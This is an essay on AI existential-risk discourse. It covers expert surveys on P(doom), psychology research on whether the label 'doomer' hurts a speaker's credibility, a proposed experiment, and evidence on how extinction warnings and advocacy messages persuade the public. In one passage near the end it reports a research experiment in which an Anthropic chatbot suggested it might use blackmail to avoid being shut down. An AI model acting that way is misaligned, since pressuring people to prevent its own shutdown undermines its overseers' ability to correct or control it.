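The best-known large survey covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Headlines in January 2024 reported that these researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That was the median, so about half of them gave 5 percent or more. Roughly 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent, according to the summary in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). The later survey that Scott Alexander cited against the corporate-plot theory found a similar level of concern.

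Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the first of these surveys may have been biased towards an alarmist view. This is a reasonable worry, because researchers who fear extinction may be more likely to respond than those who think the topic is silly. Even a sample of 2,778 people doesn't correct for that bias. There is also no reason to think that anyone can tell a 5 percent chance of extinction from a 1 percent chance, even if they are good at training models. The survey is better evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously than it is of how large the risk is.

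Severin Field tried to find out why researchers disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers on a fellowship he was attending in Cambridge. About one in ten replied, 111 in all. Two thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and roughly a tenth were safety researchers.

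Of these experts, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent thought that such risks are generally overstated, and 42 percent thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have believed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are generally overstated, a sensible position that doomers and their critics overlook when they argue. About half expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and about a third thought that people could always turn a misbehaving AI off.

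Field noticed two clusters in the answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would work. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to protect itself and wanted to wait longer before building AGI.

He also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety. Forty-seven percent knew the alignment problem at least fairly well. Only 23 percent knew scalable oversight that well, meaning ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Twenty-one percent were as familiar with instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like their own survival. Eight percent were as familiar with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

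The gap, which Field calls "striking", looks less so beside his results for four ideas from ordinary machine learning. AI researchers are specialists, and they don't know all of their own field's vocabulary. Everyone in the survey knew what machine-learning algorithms were, but 43 percent had never heard of empirical risk minimisation or had only heard of it, and 41 percent were in the same position with Markov random fields. Both come up in university courses. The equivalent figure for instrumental convergence was 63 percent.

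People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. He may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry could have come first. The safety researchers in the sample were bound to know the terms and be worried, so they strengthen the link but are little evidence about anyone else. The link is also often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

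Field ran a small experiment to test cause and effect. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and had them rate the same nine statements before and after. One reading, by Stuart Russell, explained why alignment is hard. Another came from Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, and a third from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

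Respondents became very slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance, and which text they read made little difference. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Field took the result as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews and may get defensive about them. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so a small or moderate effect would have been easy to miss.

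A minority of Field's respondents think the risks are overstated, which is a much milder view than the one the press attributes to most experts. Some hold the stronger view, including one who dismissed the assigned reading by writing, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Selection could have lowered the minority's share, since people who care about safety were probably keener to reply and Field invited some safety researchers directly. But removing the safety researchers wouldn't change the results much, because there were only about ten of them, and the academics and industry researchers also agreed on average that their colleagues should be concerned.

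None of these surveys asked whether the danger has scientific support, which is a different question from whether the danger is real. A researcher could put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent while admitting that the number is a guess, and many probably would. Most AI researchers don't expect a catastrophe, but a large share think the chance is high enough to matter, and nobody has measured that chance.

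Field's survey also gives rare evidence of what researchers think of the people who work on AI safety. Only 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Agreement was lowest in industry, where one might have expected it to be highest. Field didn't ask about "doomers", and researchers can value safety work without admiring everyone who calls for it. But many of the researchers who think the risks are overstated evidently don't resent the people studying them.

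## Does calling someone a doomer make others believe them less?

People who call someone a doomer usually want others to take that person less seriously. No published experiment seems to have tested whether the word has this effect. Such an experiment would give two groups the same warning, attributed to an "AI doomer" in one group and to someone with a neutral title in the other, then compare how much each group believed it.

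Psychology experiments with other insults and other kinds of speaker suggest that calling someone a "doomer" probably does little by itself to change what people think about AI, although it may lower their opinion of that person. Saying that someone is paid to give the warning is probably more damaging.

### How the label would have to work

For the label to make people believe a speaker less, it first has to make them see the speaker as part of a group. Someone who reads "AI doomer Yoshua Bengio" has to start thinking of Bengio as one of the doomers, and less as a prizewinning computer scientist. This can't happen if the reader has never come across the word. No poll seems to have measured how many people know it, but hardly anyone in the Pulse survey could explain effective altruism, so we can't assume that most people do. The label can also fail because of who uses it, since a Democrat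 who hears Trump call someone a doomer may trust that person more.

The reader then has to apply a stereotype of doomers to Bengio, perhaps that they are gloomy, irrational and paid to worry. Many readers may have no such stereotype, or a kinder one, since most Americans share some of the worry and the ignored scientist in a disaster film tends to be right. Bengio can also contradict the stereotype by being calm, citing evidence and saying what would change his mind.

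Finally, the reader has to believe the warning less. This depends on source credibility, which researchers often divide into competence, integrity and goodwill, or whether the audience thinks the speaker knows the subject, is honest and cares about other people. Calling someone a doomer suggests that they would predict disaster whatever the evidence. That doesn't clearly challenge any of the three, because a gloomy person can be well informed, honest and kind.

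If that were true of Bengio, a sensible listener would ignore his warning. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is very dangerous. She also thinks Bengio would be 80 percent likely to warn her if it were, and 20 percent likely if it weren't. When he warns her, she should raise her estimate to about 31 percent. If she then decides that he is so gloomy that he was 80 percent likely to warn her either way, she has learned nothing from his warning and should go back to 10 percent. She has no reason to go lower, so even if the label fully convinces her, it should only cancel the warning.

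The same reasoning applies to someone who is paid to give a warning, since that person would also give it whether or not the danger was real. Calling someone a "doomer" should logically hurt their credibility about as much as calling them "funded by billionaires," though audiences may not treat the two labels the same way.

### Which names people like

The most closely related research comes from Rethink Priorities, which runs the Pulse survey and has tested how people respond to terms used in effective altruism. In one study, about 1,200 British adults read the names and short descriptions of several causes and ideas, and rated how much they liked each on a seven-point scale. "AI safety" averaged 6.00, "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95 and "effective giving" 5.65. "Effective altruism" scored about the same as effective giving. "Longtermism", the view that improving the distant future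 is a key moral priority, averaged 4.75. The researchers estimated that 78 percent of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, but only 51 percent would rate AI safety above global catastrophic risk reduction.

These scores reflect the ideas as well as the names, because each name came with its own description. Another study came closer to isolating the names by randomly assigning about 2,100 American adults to see names alone, descriptions alone, or both. Most names did worse without a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer. Adding a description did not make people warmer towards longtermism, which was unpopular in every form.

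People who don't recognise a term therefore seem to reserve judgement until someone explains it. This may apply less to "doomer" than to a phrase like "existential security", since anyone can guess that a word containing "doom" is unflattering. But it suggests that the label would matter most in a headline, where readers see it without an explanation.

Rethink Priorities measured how much people liked a cause, and someone can like AI safety while thinking that a particular AI safety researcher is a crank. It also didn't test "doomer" or any other insult.

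The studies give a reason to distrust confident guesses about how words affect the public. The researchers set up prediction markets on six of their results before revealing them, and the forecasters got four wrong. For example, they gave only a 28 percent chance that British people would like "AI safety" more than "effective giving". According to Manifund's *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, the researchers were later surprised that messages with the phrase "doing good better" did consistently worse than messages without it. AI safety advocates and their opponents may be guessing just as badly when they are sure that the word "doomer" hurts the advocates.

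### Calling something a conspiracy theory

"Conspiracy theorist" is probably the closest insult to "doomer" that psychologists have studied in any depth. Both terms imply that someone believes something frightening for bad reasons, and people tend to resent being called either. In two experiments reported in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, Wood (2016) found no sign that calling something a "conspiracy theory" discredits it, although scholars had long assumed that it does.

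He first asked 150 Americans how likely various claims were to be true, such as that their government permits or commits terrorism at home and hides its involvement. He called the claims "ideas" for some participants and "conspiracy theories" for others. Both groups rated them 2.46 out of 5 on average.

People might already have made up their minds about such claims, so Wood invented a scandal. He showed 802 people a news article in which Canada's ruling party denied misusing public money to win an election. The headline called the accusations "corruption allegations" for about half of them and "conspiracy theories" for the rest. On a seven-point scale of how seriously they took the accusations, the two groups averaged 4.89 and 4.81.

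That gap is 0.07 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers use it to compare effects across different scales. A gap this small could easily be due to chance. But the experiment couldn't rule out an effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so it doesn't show that the label has no effect.

Wood suggested that the phrase "conspiracy theory" might hurt conspiracy theorists more than their theories, because films make conspiracies look exciting and the people who believe in them look paranoid. If "doomer" works the same way, it could make people think less of Yudkowsky without making them less worried about AI. Wood also pointed out that his participants answered anonymously. Among friends, they might have rejected a claim labeled a conspiracy theory to avoid looking like cranks.

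Later studies support Wood's finding about belief. The British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing* reported that the label made no difference to how believable or controversial people found a statement. Karen Douglas of the University of Kent and her colleagues proposed that the label and disbelief go together because people call an idea a conspiracy theory when they already find it unbelievable (PsyPost, 2022).

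The same may be true of "doomer". Someone who calls Hinton a doomer probably already thinks he is wrong. A poll could therefore find that people who use the word worry much less about AI than people who don't, even if the word had changed nobody's mind.

Harsher wording may reduce belief more than the label alone. Another team asked 1,000 American adults about President Kennedy's assassination. A third read a plain statement that people other than Lee Harvey Oswald had been involved, and another third read that this "conspiracy theory" was justified. Support for the idea averaged about 6.2 out of 10 in both groups. The remaining third read that this "unjustified belief" was "just another conspiracy theory", and their support averaged 4.8.

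Contempt may have made the difference, but the format of the question could also explain it. People in the last group had to disagree with the statement to say that they believed in a plot, while everyone else had to agree. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. If that habit moved every answer by about 0.7 points, it would account for the entire gap. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on Wood alone, particularly since critics seldom use "doomer" on its own, instead using phrases such as "doomer cult" or "Doomer Industrial Complex".

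### Attacks on motives and attacks on judgement

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of discrediting a scientist. The participants were 439 American college students in the first experiment and 199 adults from an online panel in the second. Each read a dozen scientific claims that were either invented or too obscure for anyone to have an opinion about. One claim, attributed to a Dr Martinez at the University of Oklahoma, was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers.

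Half the claims came with a sentence that attacked the research or the scientist. Participants then rated each claim, and were told to ignore what they thought of the researcher. The table shows how much less they supported a claim with an attack than the same claim without one, in standard deviations.

| What the extra sentence alleged | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| He fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
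| He fabricated data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| This study had a serious flaw | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| He had a financial conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Colleagues think he is sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| His degree is from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |

An alleged conflict of interest did about as much damage as a flaw in the study. The drops after attacks on the scientist's ability were so small that they could have been due to chance. Barnes and colleagues concluded that people care more about a scientist's honesty and good intentions than about the scientist's ability.

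Part of the difference may come from how convincing each accusation was. An ethics committee of the National Science Foundation backed the charges of fabrication, while the charge of sloppiness rested on some colleagues' opinions. The poor degree may have mattered less because the man now works at the University of Oklahoma, so he has presumably done well since he graduated.

The complaint that donors pay for AI warnings alleges a conflict of interest, so on this evidence it could do real harm, though perhaps less than such an allegation did to Dr Martinez. He took money from the company that makes the foot powder, which has an obvious reason to want to hear that its product prevents cancer. It is harder to see what a philanthropist gains when a grantee says that AI might kill everyone. Critics have to suggest a motive, such as a desire for control or for rules that favour a particular company,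 and convince the audience of it.

"Hoax" is closer to the charge of fabrication. But Trump doesn't have the authority of an ethics committee, so the charge will probably persuade only people who already trust him.

Barnes and colleagues didn't test attacks on temperament, such as "doomer". The label seems most like "sloppy", because it accuses someone of poor judgement but not dishonesty. If it has a similar effect, it lowers belief by about 0.1 standard deviations at most. But gloominess is also a kind of bias, and an audience might treat it like a financial interest.

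Accusing a scientist of fabricating data discredits both the study and the scientist, yet it reduced belief no more than pointing out an honest flaw in the study did. The researchers suggested that after one attack has destroyed most of the audience's trust, a second can do little more damage. So if a critic has already persuaded people that a researcher is paid by billionaires, also calling her a doomer may have little further effect.

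All of these people were reading about foot powder and similar subjects for the first time, and nobody answered the attacks. Most people have already heard something about AI, if only from films, and Bengio can reply to his critics. Both differences should make the effects smaller for AI.

### People who fit the stereotype

In research by Nadia Bashir and her colleagues, American and Canadian participants tended to picture feminists and environmentalists as militant, eccentric and unhygienic. Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, describes how the team tested whether this stereotype affects activists' influence. Students read about either a "typical" feminist who took part in rallies or an "atypical" one who held social events to raise money. They then read an article, supposedly by her, about the obstacles women face. Those who read about the typical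 feminist were less inclined to act for women's rights themselves. The researchers found much the same for an environmentalist in a study of 140 Americans.

Both people were feminists, so the label alone can't explain the difference. Sightline's *Who me an environmentalist* (2013) adds that a typical environmentalist motivated people less than an atypical one or an author the researchers left undefined. Matching the stereotype seems to have caused the damage. By analogy, an AI safety advocate who shouts through a megaphone outside OpenAI might put people off, while a less stereotypical advocate with the same P(doom) might not.

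Bashir's team measured what people intended to do, not what they believed. Participants who read about the typical environmentalist were less willing to associate with him, and the analysis suggested this was one reason he inspired them less. Someone might therefore agree with everything PauseAI says but avoid its meetings because of the people she expects to find there. If "doomer" encourages this reluctance, it could weaken the movement without changing opinion poll results.

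The analysis can't establish this chain of causes for certain, because the researchers randomly assigned which activist people read about, but not how much people wanted to associate with him. Some participants may have disliked his message for another reason, and not wanted to associate with him as a result. Other researchers have since found that people rate environmental activists below non-activists, but still view them favourably overall.

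### Scientists who take sides

Many scientists fear that they will lose the public's trust if they campaign for anything. Jacobs's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes how John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues tested this with an invented expert, Dr Dave Wilson. They told 1,235 Americans that he was either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist, then showed each person one of six Facebook posts by him. The mildest only reported a recent measurement of carbon dioxide. Three others described the dangers of climate change, discussed two policies or urged people to act, and the last two each endorsed a specific policy.

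Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and supporting limits on power plant emissions did him no measurable harm. The researchers concluded that people may object to the particular position a scientist takes, even if they accept scientists taking positions. Beall, Myers and colleagues studied the same question for flu, marijuana and severe weather in *Controversy matters*. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) summarises both studies as finding that advocacy reduces scientists' credibility only when the policy is very specific or highly controversial.

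Van Sebille and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 996 Dutch adults, using an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version a professor gave only the facts, and in the other he also told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers found him slightly more credible in the second version, mainly because he seemed more caring. The difference was at most about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and it may have come from the personal story rather than the advocacy, since the second version added both. But readers who weren't worried about climate change tended to find the campaigning professor less credible than the neutral one.

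This suggests that an AI researcher can call for independent safety standards, which most Americans support, without hurting her reputation much. She might lose some credibility if she called for a complete ban on superintelligence. She would also probably gain credibility with people who already share her worry and lose it with people who don't, so advocacy would widen the gap between how the two groups see her without changing her average rating much.

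People who warn about a danger may lose more credibility through their own conduct than through their advocacy. Van Sebille and colleagues describe research by Shahzeen Attari and others, who found that climate scientists lose a great deal of credibility when people hear that they use a lot of energy at home. Amodei has a similar problem, because his company builds what he warns about. On this evidence, being called a hypocrite might hurt his credibility more than being called a doomer.

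Gardening has much lower stakes than the end of the world, and these experiments also leave out much of what AI safety advocates do. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* notes that Kotcher's team didn't test opinion articles, rallies or civil disobedience. In a comment quoted by *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned that they were no "green light" for scientists to say whatever they like. Nobody was attacking Dr Wilson, so his case is evidence about what happens when an expert speaks out, and researchers still need to test what happens when opponents then call the expert names.

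### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show a random sample of adults a short warning that AI might cause human extinction. Half would read that it came from "Anna Reed, an AI doomer" and half that it came from "Anna Reed, an AI safety researcher". Everyone would rate her on Kotcher's credibility scale, which has nine statements about qualities such as competence, honesty and concern for society. In separate questions, they would estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and say whether they support a law to prevent one. These questions must be separate because the label might lower people's opinion of Reed without changing their opinion of AI.

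The experiment has to be large enough to detect a small effect. Let *d* be the true difference between the two groups in standard deviations, and *n* the number of people in each group. By chance alone, the measured difference will typically miss the true one by about √(2/*n*), which statisticians call the standard error. Under the usual 5 percent standard for a two-sided test, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.960 standard errors from zero. For an 80 percent chance of getting such a result, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors beyond that. So *d* must equal (1.960 + 0.842) × √(2/*n*), which rearranges to:

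*n* = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / *d*²

Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 requires about 393 people per group, and detecting one of 0.1 requires about 1,570, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. Wood had about 400 people per group in his second experiment, so he could expect to detect an effect of 0.2 but would probably have missed one of 0.1.

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small but might still matter in politics. If half of the people who read about a "researcher" rated Reed above a certain score, about 46 percent of those who read about a "doomer" would do so. The word would probably affect belief in the warning less than it affected Reed's credibility. If it lowered his credibility by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of lost credibility lowered belief by 0.3 standard deviations, belief would fall by only 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting that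 would take more than 1,900 people in each group.

Even so, the experiment wouldn't cost much. Wood paid his participants 80 cents each, and at that rate, paying 3,140 people would cost about $2,500 before fees. A nationally representative sample would cost more, but the groups on either side of this argument could easily afford it.

This design is flawed because "AI safety researcher" is a credential as well as a neutral description. If Reed did worse as a "doomer", the cause might be the insult or the missing credential. Researchers could fix this by calling her "an AI safety researcher" in one version and "an AI safety researcher whom critics call a doomer" in the other. They could also add a group that reads only her name.

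Testing whether the word makes Republicans doubt the person more than it does Democrats would take far more people. Even if the parties were equally represented, detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effects on the two parties would take about 12,600 people, four times the original sample. With fewer, the researchers would risk mistaking chance for a real difference between the parties.

A single survey would also miss some effects the word might have. People may need to hear it for months before it affects how they see the next warning. And survey participants have to read what Reed wrote, while anyone who sees "AI doomer" in a headline can scroll past. Researchers could test whether the word makes people skip the warning by randomising whether it appears in real headlines and counting how many people click.

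## Do warnings of extinction persuade people?

Telling people that AI might kill everyone could spur them to act, put them off, or make smaller harms seem unimportant. Experiments so far suggest that people who hear the warning believe it a little more and don't worry less about other harms. But messages about jobs and children are probably better at getting people to act.

### Does it distract from present harms?

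Many AI ethics researchers share Richard Seymour's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim on 10,800 American and British adults in three online experiments between February and June 2024.

The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, the harm it does now, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing quality would not differ between the groups. Participants then rated various outcomes on measures such as whether AI could cause them.

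Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also made people rate it as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could easily be due to chance. Whatever they had read, people thought present harms more likely than extinction.

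One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment was big enough to detect an effect of that size and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, so the earlier result was probably a fluke.

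Participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Institutions have less freedom, because a newspaper has one front page, a legislature has limited committee time, and a foundation has a fixed budget. If a donor moves a grant from algorithmic bias to extinction, people harmed by biased software lose out, even if the public is just as concerned about them. Testing whether institutions make such trade-offs would mean tracking grants, hearings and news coverage over several years. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and his experiments support this, but only for what individuals think in the few minutes after reading a headline.

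### What happens when people hear the whole argument?

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave the audience reasons for thinking AI is dangerous, whereas headlines only assert it. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what people thought at the start and at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys.

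The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent before the event to 60–80 percent after it. Sixty-one percent of people gave the same answer both times, a third gave a higher one afterward, and 7 percent gave a lower one. People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more. The table excludes one person who had never heard the arguments.

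| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups had started with similar estimates, so different starting points don't explain why the newcomers moved further. The simplest explanation is that the arguments were new to the newcomers, while the experts had already taken them into account. Severin Field's experiment fits this, since his short readings barely changed AI researchers' views. But people without a settled opinion are also more likely to go along with a confident speaker, and the newcomers became much surer of their estimates after only an hour.

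The survey had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the result came from Soares's arguments and how much from the audience's wish to agree with him. Outside events probably didn't change many minds during the talk, but everyone in the room knew which answer he would like. Soares was also assessing his own talk, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later.

The audience was unusual too. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The event is decent evidence that the argument can persuade interested newcomers, but most people would never go to such a talk.

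Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, reports a bigger effect from a much smaller effort. He had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk. They spent three minutes on average, including the questions, and 79 percent said they had become more concerned. But 20 of the 100 were his friends and family, and nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. He also asked people directly whether the reading had affected their concern, and many people will say it had out of politeness. The answer options included three for "more" and one for "less".

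### Why some people reject it

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and why. About 31 percent disagreed. Of these, 36 percent said that other problems mattered more, 23 percent that AI would not cause extinction, and 22 percent that AI was not a threat yet. About 9 percent said that people would stay in control of AI, and another 9 percent mentioned its benefits. Only 3 percent brought up science fiction.

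The most common objection was partly to the wording of the statement, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people thought the comparison absurd, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Someone who says this might still want strict rules for AI, so the 31 percent probably includes people who would support much of what the signatories want.

Some people who doubted AI would cause extinction worried about other harms, such as governments using AI against their own citizens. One of the researchers in Field's survey likewise thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". For people like these, the word "extinction" may reduce a warning's plausibility more than it increases its urgency. Rethink Priorities raised this possibility but couldn't test it, because everyone read the same statement.

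The "not yet" answers have become the least convincing. One person couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that the danger was far off. Another had written a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Several people who expected humans to stay in control said that a machine only does what someone programs it to do, a claim that is hard to defend after the Hugging Face attack.

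But many of these people also assumed that they could wait to deal with a danger until it arrived. Advances in AI don't refute that assumption. An advocate would have to explain why preparing for the danger takes years, and a one-sentence statement is too short for that.

None of the common reasons was about who had signed the statement or what the signers stood to gain. The question was about the statement rather than its signers, so this is only a hint, but most people who rejected the warning in 2023 seem to have rejected the claim itself.

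### Jobs and children instead

If extinction seems remote, advocates could talk about more immediate concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They think the risk of extinction is real, but that talking about it is a poor way to get the public to demand action. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, the marketers' group.

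In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. They wanted messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and was among the bottom two themes for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

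This method only ranks messages against each other, so the losing message might still persuade some people, and even the winner might not get anyone to sign anything. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one odd message can skew a theme's average, as a line about AI being a good therapist lowered the average for mental health. Still, the result held across most groups, and it matches polls in which people say extinction worries them but rank it below other issues.

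The evidence for the paper's explanation is weaker than the evidence for its ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the ranking to three habits of mind, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these affects how people think about AI.

The researchers argue that people avoid reminders of death, so a message like "everyone dies" makes them defensive and they dismiss it. But in experiments, headlines about extinction made people believe in it slightly more, and none of the newcomers at Harvard lowered their estimate. The paper's own examples don't fit the argument either, because they also involve death. It reports that stories about teenagers who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots have gripped the public, and it counts *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success. The researchers explain that exception by noting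 that many viewers remembered the Second World War, which would make the danger feel familiar but no less deadly.

They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI ability doubles every three months. After two years it has doubled eight times and is 256 times as great. Someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first three months would predict that it is only nine times as great. This mistake could explain some of the "not yet" answers that Rethink Priorities collected. But people can accept a warning from someone they trust without following the arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tested whether correcting the mistake makes them more worried about AI.

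The best-supported of the three ideas is that people take more interest in things they can connect to their own lives. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this, one about cuts to science funding and one about cyberattacks on satellites. Some participants spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about how the problem would affect them personally. In the science experiment, the story began with a 14-month wait to see a specialist. Other participants read a story by an expert or wrote about something unrelated.

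Compared with reading the expert's story, writing the personal story made both problems feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It also raised support for action, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. The stories differed in other ways besides how personal they were. For example, the expert's story about science described a girl whose cancer was cured. But people who knew little about the subject tended to change most, as at Harvard.

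Neither experiment was about AI risk. If the finding also applies to AI risk, advocates could keep talking about extinction as long as they made it less remote by setting it somewhere their audience recognises.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. Ten months later, in autumn 2026, Jacob Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience, and most Americans told pollsters that they took the possibility of extinction seriously. Those responses are very hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion.

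The paper's more modest claim, that concrete harms move people to act, was better supported, since voters at the November midterms were angrier about data centres than about extinction. Polls measure what people believe, and nobody has shown that many of those who believed Coxon acted on that belief.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by ordinary harms will also help with extraordinary ones. A scandal about chatbots and children could lead to compulsory testing and independent audits, which regulators could later use on more dangerous systems. They concede that it could instead lead only to age limits.

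### Paying for an audience

For about a decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, think tanks and officials to take existential risk seriously. By spring 2026, some advocacy groups were paying YouTube and TikTok creators to reach the general public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The Frame Fellowship gathered about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, ending with an event in Berkeley. They included former climate activists and someone who made videos about romance novels. At least 60 percent of their posts during the fellowship had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mainly discusses AI and jobs, and about 70 percent of her audience are women. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a similar programme.

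ControlAI's figures show why groups pay for videos on other people's channels. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million.

Those viewers came for a presenter they already liked, who may not share the sponsor's fears. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing view seriously. Nobody has published evidence of how many viewers changed their minds. Sponsorship also carries a risk, because allegations of a financial interest damage trust in a speaker, and critics already call AI safety a funded campaign.

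Some creators have found that mentioning death attracts viewers. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views. YouTube might have promoted it later anyway, so the new title may not explain its success. But it is another case that doesn't fit well with the theory that people turn away from reminders of death.

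Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs the research group Palisade, practised his warning on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He learned to drop technical terms and say, "I think we might all die." People usually asked him to go on. Curiosity is weak evidence of persuasion, but his experience suggests that jargon puts people off more than the subject does.

### How frank to be

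Ladish's bluntness is fairly new in AI safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says the movement has mostly played an "inside game", working behind the scenes with decision-makers. That encourages moderate language. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, writing as Leahy and Gabe, describe and then attack the reasoning behind it. Someone who wants to halt AGI development may think a halt is politically impossible, and fear that asking for one will make officials ignore more realistic proposals. So they ask for something smaller and avoid mentioning a halt.

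There is a case for moderate language, since the experiments on scientists who campaign suggest that a divisive proposal can damage a speaker's credibility. Moderate language also keeps allies. Labour unions joined Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders in endorsing the declaration on keeping humans in charge, and some of them might have refused to sign one that predicted extinction.

Leahy and Gabe reply that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leaves people with a false impression, whatever the speaker's intentions. They also think it is bad strategy, because if everyone who wants a halt asks for something milder, nobody can tell how many people want one, and each of them keeps thinking a halt is impossible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries that many people in AI safety are too close to the AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

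In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners respond to how an advocate seems to feel about her belief that AI will kill everyone. They treat the belief as shameful if she seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she treats the danger as obvious and serious. Some people who share his concern answered that confidence helps, but that treating a claim as obvious is usually a mistake when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Others doubted that many advocates were holding back out of fear.

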